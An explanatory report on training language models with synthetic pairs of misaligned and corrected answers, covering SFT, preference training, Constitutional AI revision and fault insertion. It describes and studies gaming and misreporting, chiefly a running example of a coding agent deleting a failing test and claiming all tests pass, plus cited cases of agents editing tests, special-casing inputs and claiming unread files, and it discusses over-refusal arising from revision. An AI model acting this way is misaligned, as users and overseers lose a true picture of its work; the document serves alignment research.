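# Training AI models on synthetic pairs of misaligned and corrected behaviour

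## What a misaligned and corrected pair is, and how a model learns from one

Developers can change how a language model behaves by training it on paired examples. The misaligned half of each pair shows behaviour the developer does not want, and the corrected half shows acceptable behaviour in the same situation. When both halves answer the same prompt, they form a contrastive pair. People can write such pairs by hand, but developers now often have a language model write one or both halves, which makes the pairs synthetic data. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training language models, defines synthetic data broadly as any training data that an AI model helped generate.

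Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to make the test suite pass for a small date-handling program. Eleven of the twelve automated tests pass, but the one that checks 29 February fails, and the agent does not manage to fix the bug. In the misaligned version, the agent deletes the failing test, runs the suite again and reports that all tests pass. The report is literally true, since every remaining test does pass. In the corrected version, the agent leaves the test alone, reports that 11 of 12 tests pass, and explains that the program wrongly rejects 29 February.

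Real agents do much the same. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to update, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted".

### What training changes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

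$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two versions in the example are possible answers to the same prompt, so the model already gives some probability to each. Training on the pair shifts probability away from answers like the misaligned version, $y^-$, and towards answers like the corrected one, $y^+$. This exact program and transcript won't come up again, so the training is useful only if the shift carries over to other test suites and other ways of hiding a failure.

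### Three ways to train on the pair

Training a model to "map" the misaligned version onto the corrected one can mean three different things, and each needs a different training record.

In the simplest case the model imitates the corrected version. The standard tool is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, SFT continues the next-token training that produced the model in the first place, but on prompts that come with a suitable answer. It minimises

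$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

which shrinks as the model gives more probability to each token of the corrected version. The sum usually runs over the answer only, a practice that Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, sums up by saying that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. The misaligned version appears nowhere in this record. It may have done its work earlier, as a draft for a model to revise, which is how Anthropic's Constitutional AI method produces its SFT data.

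Imitation can work with little data. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which mixing 500 safe answers into a large set of ordinary instructions substantially reduced a model's harmful output. But the record contains no information about what to avoid. Raising the probability of an honest report lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the loss does not specifically penalize deleting the test.

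The second way uses both halves. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and here the corrected version is the chosen one. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, is that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The loss for one pair is then

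$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model scores both versions equally, it gives the right preference a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the honest report two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the deletion two points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly adjusts the model to favour the honest report.

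The reward model then supplies the signal for reinforcement learning. The target model, meaning the one whose behaviour the developer wants to change, writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

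The second term penalises drift away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Jurafsky and Martin warn that without this term, training the model to score highly on a small amount of preference data would typically make it forget what it learned in pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the target model directly on the pairs.

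In preference training, the loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model can therefore fit the example perfectly and still give a high score to deleting the test, provided that it scores the honest report higher. Lambert notes in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and that sometimes all of them are wrong. The pair also ranks only two answers, so a pair about deleting a test does not directly rank other ways of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the expected value, or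 redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

The third way uses the misaligned version as input. The model reads the request and the bad answer and learns, usually by SFT, to write the good one. This produces a reviser, a model that revises other models' drafts, such as Aligner. Training the reviser doesn't change the model that wrote the draft. This limits its use for agents, because an agent may already have removed the test by the time the reviser reads the final report, and the reviser can then only change the report to disclose the removal.

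For the date program, the three records look like this:

| Way of training | What the model reads | What it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | "Make the test suite pass", plus the program and its tests | Target: "11 of 12 tests pass. The 29 February test fails because the program rejects that date." |
| Preference | The same | Chosen: the report above. Rejected: the deletion, then "All tests pass." |
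| Rewriting | The same, followed by the deletion and "All tests pass." | Target: "11 of 12 tests pass. The 29 February test fails because the program rejects that date." |

### Whose answers the pair contains

Records that look the same can differ in value depending on which model wrote them. Data is on-policy when the target model wrote the answers, and off-policy when a different model or a person did. Lambert notes that people use the term more loosely for preference data, where answers from the current family of models usually count as on-policy.

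The distinction matters because models act and write differently. Another model might delete the test with a command that the target model never uses, and describe the result in a style that the target model never writes. Making that answer less probable changes little, because it was already unlikely. Long transcripts add a second problem. A model trained only on another author's work sees only the situations that author got into, and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In a classic analysis of imitation learning, the expected loss can grow with the square of the sequence length, and training on the learner's own attempts can reduce that to linear growth. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee, because the mathematical assumptions do not carry over cleanly. The analogy is still suggestive for an agent that runs fifty commands before it reaches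 the failing test.

SFT tolerates off-policy data better than preference training does. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT. Developers take the most trouble to use the target model's own output in preference training.

### Parallel text as a forerunner

Rewriting is the oldest of the three uses. Well before anyone applied it to AI agents, researchers studying offensive and biased language collected parallel text, in which each objectionable sentence has a neutral counterpart. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant and colleagues (2019) collected 180,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had revised for neutrality, each with its wording before and after the edit. One set of their experiments used only edits that changed or deleted a single word. These are close to minimal pairs, whose halves differ only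 in what makes one of them unacceptable.

Wikipedia's edit history supplied those pairs for free. Most offensive text has no such history, so Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, paid crowd workers to write the neutral half. One worker rewrote a sentence, for example changing "this moron" to "this person", and other workers checked that the new version kept the meaning and was no longer offensive. The project produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences at about seven cents each. The workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, although nobody had told them to edit lightly. They could decline to rewrite a sentence if removing the insult would also remove its meaning.

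Researchers have since used language models for part of this work, with uneven results. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) took real toxic sentences in four languages and had nine open models write neutral versions, producing 16,000 pairs. Detoxification models trained on this data beat models trained on human rewrites, even with the same number of pairs. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) covers the reverse case, where language models wrote the toxic half. Their insults were repetitive, and detoxifiers trained on fully synthetic data did significantly worse than those trained on human-annotated data. So the models wrote good corrections but poor toxic text, perhaps because their developers had trained them so hard not to offend. If this holds more widely, the misaligned version in a synthetic pair is more likely to be poor than the corrected one.

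### Why developers make pairs instead of collecting them

The obvious reason to use a model is price. Lambert puts the cost of a single preference judgement in 2026 at a dollar or more from a human, sometimes above ten, and under a cent from an AI model. Logacheva and colleagues paid seven cents for a rewrite of one short sentence, but judging a long coding session takes someone who can read code. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a lot of bias. Random errors tend to average out over many examples, whereas a model that always misjudges the same thing repeats that mistake throughout the data.

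Some misbehaviour is also hard to find. Zhang judged that severe overselling of results occurred in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% of sessions in Transluce's own traffic. Even at the higher rate, a developer who wanted 1,000 examples would have to search more than 55,000 sessions, and only some of those examples would involve tests. It is quicker to give a model impossible tasks and record when it cheats. In 2025, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues built from realistic software projects, though on only 2.9% of a set built from short programming puzzles. This method may now produce fewer examples. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which is good for users but leaves fewer natural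 examples to train on.

Some faults are common, however. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked twelve leading agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it did not tell the user. A developer could collect real examples of that behaviour for the misaligned half of each pair and write only the correction.

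The remaining reason is that the developer can control how the two halves differ. If a developer took a dishonest report from one real session and an honest one from another, the honest one might also be longer, more polite and about a different program, and the model could learn any of those differences. Writing both halves for the same situation lets the developer keep everything else the same, but this takes care. Lambert describes asking a model twice for a poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction to start each sentence with g. The two poems share a subject but almost no wording. The date-program pair also has more than one difference, because in the misaligned half the agent both deletes the test and doesn't mention it. To find out which of these the model has learned to avoid, a developer would need another version in which the agent deletes the test and says so.

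## Writing the misaligned answer first and then correcting it

Two answers that a model writes separately tend to differ in almost every way, as Lambert's goldfish poems did. One way to avoid this is to write the misaligned answer first and have a model edit it, so that the unedited parts are the same in both. Many such methods derive from the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022.

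### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They needed a model that would readily give bad answers, so they used one that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful and usually complied with harmful requests. The prompts came from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a language model given a few examples wrote another 140,335.

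Each prompt then goes through the same cycle:

1. The model answers. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app (a made-up one) called VeryEasyHack.
2. A fixed instruction asks the same model to criticise its answer. One version begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful" and goes on to list other faults, such as racism. For the wifi answer, the model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
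3. Another fixed instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advised against the hacking and gave those two reasons.
4. Software attaches the new answer to the original prompt, as if it had been the model's first attempt, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_0$ for the first answer, and $c_k$ and $y_k$ for the critique and revision in round $k$:

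$$y_0 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{k-1}, p_k), \qquad y_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{k-1}, c_k, p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is a principle, meaning a critique instruction with its matching revision instruction. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many quite similar, and drew one at random for each round. Four rounds on 182,831 prompts come to 731,324 revisions. The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples of both before each request.

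They then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the prompts and the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the model useful, they mixed in two ordinary helpful answers to each of 135,296 harmless prompts. The first answers and the critiques were not training targets, so this is imitation in the sense of the previous section, and nothing in the training record marks the VeryEasyHack answer as worse.

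Crowdworkers judged the trained model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. They judged it less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues meant the trained model as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which made it much less harmful. That later stage used preference pairs, each consisting of two new answers that a model had compared. It did not use the existing pairs of drafts and revisions.

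### What more rounds and written critiques add

Bai and colleagues scored the answers after each revision with reward models trained on human comparisons. The harmlessness score rose every time, while the helpfulness score fell. A reward model trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness also gave higher scores each time. After reading samples, they judged that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. They also warned that high reward-model scores are less reliable, so some of the gain from the later revisions may not be real.

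One of their examples shows that later rounds can make needless edits. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the first answer gives tips. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The model writes in its second critique that this answer is perfect, but revises it anyway. In its fourth critique, it writes that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the prompt suggests a child. The fourth revision drops the point about the law and adds a line about treating others respectfully. Such edits do little harm in SFT, but in a contrastive pair each one is another difference between the halves that the target model could learn.

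Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Writing a critique first made smaller models' revisions less harmful but made almost no difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but an inaccurate critique followed by a good revision is poor evidence of why the model made its changes.

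### One critique and one revision for the coding agent

In the date-program example, the draft is the transcript in which the agent deletes the 29 February test and reports that all tests pass. A principle about toxic or illegal content would not cover this behaviour. The developer needs a principle about this kind of fault, such as "Identify any way in which the agent weakened a check that the user relies on, or gave the user a false picture of the program."

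The prompts in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a study of how to learn alignment principles from people's reasons and values, offer a convenient format. The critic returns a rationale and a short list of required changes, and the reviser may act only on that critique. Applied to the example, one round could look like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Draft | The agent deletes the failing test and reruns the suite. Report: "All tests pass." |
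| Critique: rationale | The deleted test was the only one that showed the fault, and the user would now think the program works. |
| Critique: required changes | Keep the 29 February test. Report that it fails, and why. |
| Revision | The agent leaves the test alone. Report: "11 of 12 tests pass. The 29 February test fails because the program rejects that date." |

A vaguer critique would probably lead to a worse revision. If the critique covers only the misleading report, the reviser may write "I removed one test and the others pass", which is honest but leaves the user without the test. A capable reviser might also go too far and fix the date bug. The corrected version would then differ from the misaligned one in both honesty and success, and the target model might learn only that working code is better than broken code.

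Unlike chat answers, transcripts also contain test results that a revision can make wrong. If the reviser removes the deletion, the draft's results no longer fit, because they came from running the suite after the deletion. A model that rewrites the whole transcript then has to make up new ones. It is safer to cut the transcript just before the deletion and have an agent that can see the critique continue from there, actually running its commands. The developer then removes the critique before training, because the deployed agent won't have one. Everything before the cut is identical in both versions.

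### Direct Principle Feedback

Constitutional AI produced pairs of drafts and revisions but did not use them as pairs. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) trains on such pairs with DPO, treating the draft as the rejected answer and the revision as the chosen one. Castricato and colleagues note that a Hugging Face team also ran DPO on answers from before and after revision at about the same time, as part of a replication of Constitutional AI.

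Castricato and colleagues applied the method to a narrow fault, in which a chatbot brings up a topic after its operator has told it to avoid that topic and steer towards another. In one of their examples, a chatbot that advises on British universities has been told not to discuss American ones. They had GPT-4 propose subjects of everyday conversation, then about 2,500 pairs of rivals within those subjects, such as Nike and Adidas, and they checked both lists by hand.

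The misaligned versions took more work. Each dialogue had to drift naturally from the permitted topic to the forbidden one and end with the chatbot mentioning it. StableBeluga2-70B, the open model that wrote the dialogues, could not do this well enough when given only the two topics and some themes to link them. It did much better when it planned the conversation first. In one plan, where the forbidden topic was live orchestral performance, the conversation would move from musical tastes to favourite concerts to crossover concerts, and end with a recommendation to hear an orchestra.

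The same model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to remove the forbidden topic. When the plan was still in the prompt, the rewrites tended to keep the topic, presumably because the plan called for it, so Castricato and colleagues removed the plan before the critique and revision. The same problem could occur in other pipelines. A developer who prompts an agent to cheat to get a misaligned version should probably keep that prompt out of the reviser's input.

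Next came the filters. Castricato and colleagues cut each dialogue at the chatbot's first mention of the forbidden topic, and then threw out any dialogue in which:

- the chatbot still mentioned the topic before its last reply
- the last reply did not mention it before revision
- the last reply still mentioned it after revision

Software made these checks by comparing spellings and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The similarity cut-off was 0.8, which seemed to improve the data without discarding too much of it. These rules make it likely that only one half of each pair contains the fault, but they do not check whether the reviser changed anything else.

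The dataset contained 162,000 dialogues in 29 domains. Producing it took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and prototyping took at least ten times as long. Castricato and colleagues used it to train two existing chat models, OpenHermes-7B and OpenHermes-13B, with no further SFT. They set DPO's β fairly high, at 0.5, to keep the models close to their starting points. This table gives the share of test conversations in which each model mentioned the forbidden topic:

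| Model | Without the instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction had no effect on the 13B model. Afterwards, it cut the mention rate by more than half, almost to GPT-4's level. The rate without the instruction stayed at 34%, so the model had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid these topics in general. Nearly all of this improvement came in the first pass through the data, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

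The test topics did not appear in training, which rules out simple memorisation. But the same pipeline wrote the test conversations, so the experiment does not show how the model would do with real users. GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own, although it agreed with two human annotators on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample of 200. Castricato and colleagues argue that revising an answer gives better control over how the two halves of a pair differ than ranking independent answers does, but they didn't train a model on ranked answers to check. Their result shows that revision pairs work for this fault, but not whether they work better than ranked ones.

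Researchers still train models on drafts and their revisions. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that critiques and revises a model's answers while the model is in use, then reuses the original and revised answers as training data. They report that fine-tuning a model on these answers brought it closer to the stated principles.

### What this order of work secures

Starting from a bad answer has two advantages. The failure can be realistic, because a model produced it in response to the prompt. The correction also addresses that specific failure, because the reviser worked from the bad answer.

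If the target model writes the misaligned draft, the draft is on-policy and shows a mistake that the target really makes. Castricato and colleagues instead had a 70B model write the failures from a plan, then trained smaller models on them. All of these models descended from Llama 2, because its licence did not allow them to train unrelated models on the data. The dialogues read naturally, but they may not have contained the mistakes that the OpenHermes targets were most likely to make.

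Bad answers have also become harder to get. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, found that two established sets of red-team prompts drew no harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash in manual tests, so they had to use a more devious set, from which 58 of 100 trial prompts worked. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a helpful-only model, but a developer who can use only safety-trained models can't do that.

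### How revisions go wrong

The most obvious failure is a revision that leaves the fault in. Delage and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 1,000 adversarial prompts to three models and had each model revise its own answers in two ways. One was the Constitutional AI procedure, with four rounds and general principles. The other took a single round, in which the model checked its answer against articles of the French penal code that matched the type of request. GPT-5 judged the results:

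| Model | Harmful at first | After four rounds with general principles | After one round with matching laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Even the stronger models left about one answer in seven harmful after four attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the figures for general principles were higher, at 19% for the two stronger models and 43% for Mistral. If a developer used the Mistral revisions for SFT, roughly three in ten records would teach the target model harmful answers. Preference training does less damage as long as the revision is better than the draft, but a pair with a harmful revision shows only that one harmful answer is preferable to another.

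Choosing a principle that fits the fault seems to help a good deal. When the principle is drawn at random from a general list, the model may spend a round looking for sexism in an answer whose problem is fraud. But the comparison probably overstates how much the laws help, because Delage and colleagues chose some of the legal articles with red-team prompts in mind, left out requests outside their five legal themes, and gave the reviser a longer and stricter instruction in the legal version. They compared only the revisions and did not go on to train a model.

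Revisers also change things that were fine. Bell and colleagues try to limit this by having the model rate its answer from 1 to 5 on every principle and revise only if some rating falls below 3. This rule would have ended the grocery-store example after the first revision, if the model's rating had matched its verdict of "perfect". The rule also means that no pair is made to correct a fault the model misses. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that a simpler fix, adding "if necessary" to the critique instruction, stopped small models from flagging and rewriting harmless answers.

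The wording of the revision instruction can introduce differences unrelated to the fault being corrected. The template in *Beyond Preferences* restricts the reviser to addressing the critique, but it also requires a short answer. If the drafts are long, the corrected versions will be consistently shorter, and a model trained on the pairs may learn to be brief. Delage and colleagues found that early revisions could be overly strict and almost rude, so they told the reviser to stay polite, kind and educational. This improves the answers, but it gives every corrected version a similar tone, even when the draft's tone was not at fault.

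The easiest way to remove harmful content is to refuse. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* prompts the reviser to refuse politely, with an explanation, whenever the question itself is harmful. For some requests that is the right answer. But if most corrected versions in a dataset are refusals, the target model can score well by refusing anything that resembles the prompts. Bai and colleagues say that their revisions were rarely evasive, yet helpfulness scores fell with each round. A later replication, *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), found that harmlessness rose 40% and helpfulness fell 9%. In the coding example, the equivalent would be an agent that never deletes a test because it declines to work on test suites at all, which would make it useless for the job.

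### Revision in developers' own recipes

Google has used revision since its first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), the developers put parts of Google's content policy into prompts as "constitutions" and had a language model revise responses and choose between candidates. They recognised that simply refusing on policy grounds is harmless but not helpful.

By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google was using revision to correct both policy violations and refusals where an acceptable answer existed. It produced the better responses for SFT through a mixture of human editing and recipes "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI". When the model had refused, the refusal was the misaligned version and the helpful answer was the corrected one. Gemini 2.0 had refused many harmless requests, and 2.0 Flash scored 13% lower than 1.5 Flash on helpfulness and instruction following. Gemini 2.5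 Flash scored 14% higher than 1.5 Flash. Google also changed its reinforcement learning and other training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the revised answers.

Two recipes from 2026 revise answers that were meant to be good from the start. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company's current models help produce their successors' training data, including responses in line with the constitution and rankings of possible responses. In one such pipeline, described by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Claude Why*, the model already writes its first draft under instructions to respect the constitution, but removing the rewriting step still raised misalignment substantially, to 19%.

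The other comes from Reflection, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model with the safety policy in its prompt writes several answers to each request, including its reasoning. A judge discards those that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model rewrites the remaining answers so that the reasoning reads like general thinking about safety instead of reciting the policy. Reflection then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the target model on the result, so that the model has to supply the reasoning itself.

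This recipe still uses bad answers, but earlier, to choose the prompts. In each round, Reflection trained a model, searched for prompts that made it either help with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and added those prompts to the next round's data. The answers to those prompts are written from scratch, which avoids the risk of a reviser leaving part of the fault behind. But if a developer later wants contrastive pairs from the same data, the bad and good answers will have little in common beyond the prompt.

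## Other ways to generate the two versions

Revision keeps the two versions similar, but it needs a suitable bad answer to start from. A developer can instead ask a model for both versions, damage a good answer, take the versions from different models, or steer a model while it writes. Most of these methods don't need a judge to decide which version is better, because the developer knows how each was produced. Labelling therefore takes little effort, but the labels are sometimes wrong.

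### Opposed prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had an unaligned model continue each of about 40,000 conversations twice. They put a note in brackets just before each answer, describing one, for example, as a "harmless, helpful response" and the other as a "harmful, unhelpful response". They wrote 16 such pairs of notes for harmlessness, including one that contrasted "a very kind person" with "a really evil person", and drew a pair at random for each conversation. They used the answer that followed the good note as the chosen half, without checking what it contained.

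The two notes should differ in the quality that matters and otherwise be as similar as possible, because even small hints in them affected the trained model. When the good notes mentioned politeness, the model soon learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions.

They compared this method with the usual one, in which a model answers the same prompt twice and then judges which answer is better. They trained a reward model on each set of pairs and used it to guide reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B. The table compares the model trained on opposed prompts with the one trained on judged pairs. The human scores for the two models add up to 9, and the GPT-4 figure is the share of comparisons the first model won.

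| Task | 7B generator: human scores | 7B: GPT-4 | 30B generator: human scores | 30B: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 to 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 to 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 to 4.24 | 35.9% |

Opposed prompts helped the small generator most because it was a poor judge. The harmlessness reward model built on its judgements agreed with people on only 36% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may simply react to the word "harmful". The reward model built on opposed prompts agreed with people on 52% of comparisons, only slightly better than guessing.

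In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the answer pairs from opposed prompts but had the judge relabel them. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% of comparisons at 7B and 55% at 30B. So the 7B model could write a better and a worse answer on request but couldn't reliably tell them apart. Current judges are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so labels taken from the prompts are less useful now than in 2023.

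Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PopAlign*, tried the idea with a stronger generator, Yi-34B-Chat, and added five other kinds of contrast. They then checked how often GPT-4 preferred the half that was supposed to be better, using a sample of 200 pairs:

| What differs between the halves | GPT-4 agrees with the label |
|---|---|
| A note asking for a good or bad answer, as in RLCD | 75.5% |
| Worked examples of good or bad answers | 76.5% |
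| A request to think first about how to write a good or bad answer | 91.5% |
| Model size (34 or 6 billion parameters) | 88.0% |
| The model's rank on public leaderboards | 84.0% |
| A first answer or an improved second attempt | 55.5% |

If GPT-4's judgements are correct, the simple note produces a mislabelled pair one time in four. Having the model think first works much better, much as planning the conversation improved the dialogues of Castricato and colleagues. Revision may still work in other settings despite the low figure for second attempts, because the first attempt here was an ordinary answer that may have had no particular fault to remove.

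Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Yi-6B-Chat on all six kinds of pair. The trained model beat the original in 64% of comparisons on helpfulness but only 52% on harmlessness. It also beat a model trained only on the notes in 64% of harmlessness comparisons, so training on the notes alone may have made the model more harmful. Evidently, pairing a "good" answer with a "bad" one doesn't ensure that the two differ in safety.

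A model can also generate both versions from a single prompt. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024), Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues gave a model a passage from IBM's business conduct guidelines and asked for a question, an answer faithful to the passage's values and an answer that contradicted them. They produced 164,000 pairs from 78 passages, about 2,100 per passage. After SFT on other questions about the same document, DPO on these pairs raised the average win rate from 60% to 62%. In a second experiment, on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the average win rate fell from 65% to 64%. They found it hard to get varied, high-quality scenarios even from a strong model.

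An instruction to misbehave guarantees even less with agents, because the agent may try and fail. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns one scenario outline into either a safe or an unsafe transcript, then keeps only transcripts in which the agent's visible behaviour supports the label. *MobileGrail* (2026) covers agents that operate phone apps, and keeps an unsafe transcript only if the software records an effect that the user had not authorised.

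*MobileGrail* uses an unusual safe counterpart, in which the agent performs the same operation but the user has authorised it or the content is acceptable. In the date-program example, the agent would delete the 29 February test because the user had asked it to. The prompts differ, so this is not a contrastive pair, but such examples could keep a model from learning that deleting a test is always wrong.

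### Inserting a fault into a good answer

Corruption is the reverse of revision, in that a model takes a good answer and adds a specified fault. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) had the target model itself damage the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts. Each instruction named one of three faults: a factual or calculation error, a logical flaw, or a hallucination (invented information). They then trained the target model on the original and damaged answers, mostly with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs both good and bad answers but not in pairs.

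They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Qwen2.5-7B originally picked the true answer 42% of the time. Training with UltraFeedback's own rejected answers raised this to 51%, and training with damaged answers raised it to 60%. Llama-3-8B improved from 36% to 55% but lost two to six points on maths and reasoning tests. Qwen2.5-14B gained only one point on TruthfulQA. These scores concern facts about the world, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent would admit to deleting a test.

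Inserting unspecified errors raised Qwen2.5-7B's average across all the benchmarks from 64.3 to 68.5. Using a mixture of the three named types of error raised it to 70.2, so specifying the type helped, but less than inserting errors did. The average barely changed when the damaged answers were almost entirely wrong. Errors inserted by a 72B model produced the same TruthfulQA score as errors Qwen2.5-7B inserted itself, so the target model didn't need a stronger model's help. Errors from a 1.5B model raised that score by only two points.

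The labels were imperfect here too. Qwen2.5-72B detected hallucinations in 6,515 answers before any were inserted and in 47,069 afterwards. If it checked one answer per prompt, roughly a quarter of the insertions either failed or went undetected. Rao and colleagues also observed that answers with inserted hallucinations tended to be noticeably shorter, so the target could tell the two versions apart by length, which is irrelevant.

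In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) corrupted agent behaviour to build a test for monitoring systems, and did not train an agent. They began with safe transcripts of tasks such as banking and travel booking. A model proposed places where something could go wrong, and the researchers chose one to three of these and changed an action, a tool call, a record of progress or a report at each. A model then wrote the rest of the transcript to fit. In one typical fault, the email tool returns an error and the agent tells the user that it sent the message.

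After automatic checks removed the obvious failures, three people reviewed each of the 1,147 remaining transcripts, including the safe ones, and unanimously accepted only 685. The transcripts in the final set average 24 steps, and in a transcript that long, a single change can easily contradict a later step. AuraGen, an earlier system cited in *StepGuard* (2026), avoided this problem by changing only the agent's plan. But a plan contains no tool results, so it can't show an agent misreporting one. *StepGuard* instead uses safe and unsafe transcripts that are identical up to the critical decision.

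For the date program, corruption can separate the two faults that the original pair combines, deleting the test and giving a false report. A developer starts with the transcript in which the agent leaves the test alone and reports that 11 of 12 tests pass. If the developer changes only the report, to "All 12 tests pass", the agent lies but its actions are still correct. The developer can also insert the deletion and have the agent disclose it, which gives a bad action followed by an honest report. As with revision, the developer needs to actually rerun the test suite for this second version.

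### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

A developer who already has answers from several models can make pairs without special instructions. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, paired answers from models of different strengths, such as InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. DPO on these pairs improved the model substantially even after further SFT had stopped helping, and starting with easier pairs before moving to harder ones improved it further. The method also improved Orca, a model already trained on GPT-4's answers, enough to outperform ChatGPT.

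The PopAlign figures of 84% and 88% suggest that a model's strength is a fairly good guide to overall quality, but it is a worse guide to a particular kind of misbehaviour. A weak agent might fail to fix the date bug and say so, while a stronger one deletes the test and reports success. Labelling by strength would then reward the deception. This is a realistic worry because GPT-5 has cheated on impossible tasks.

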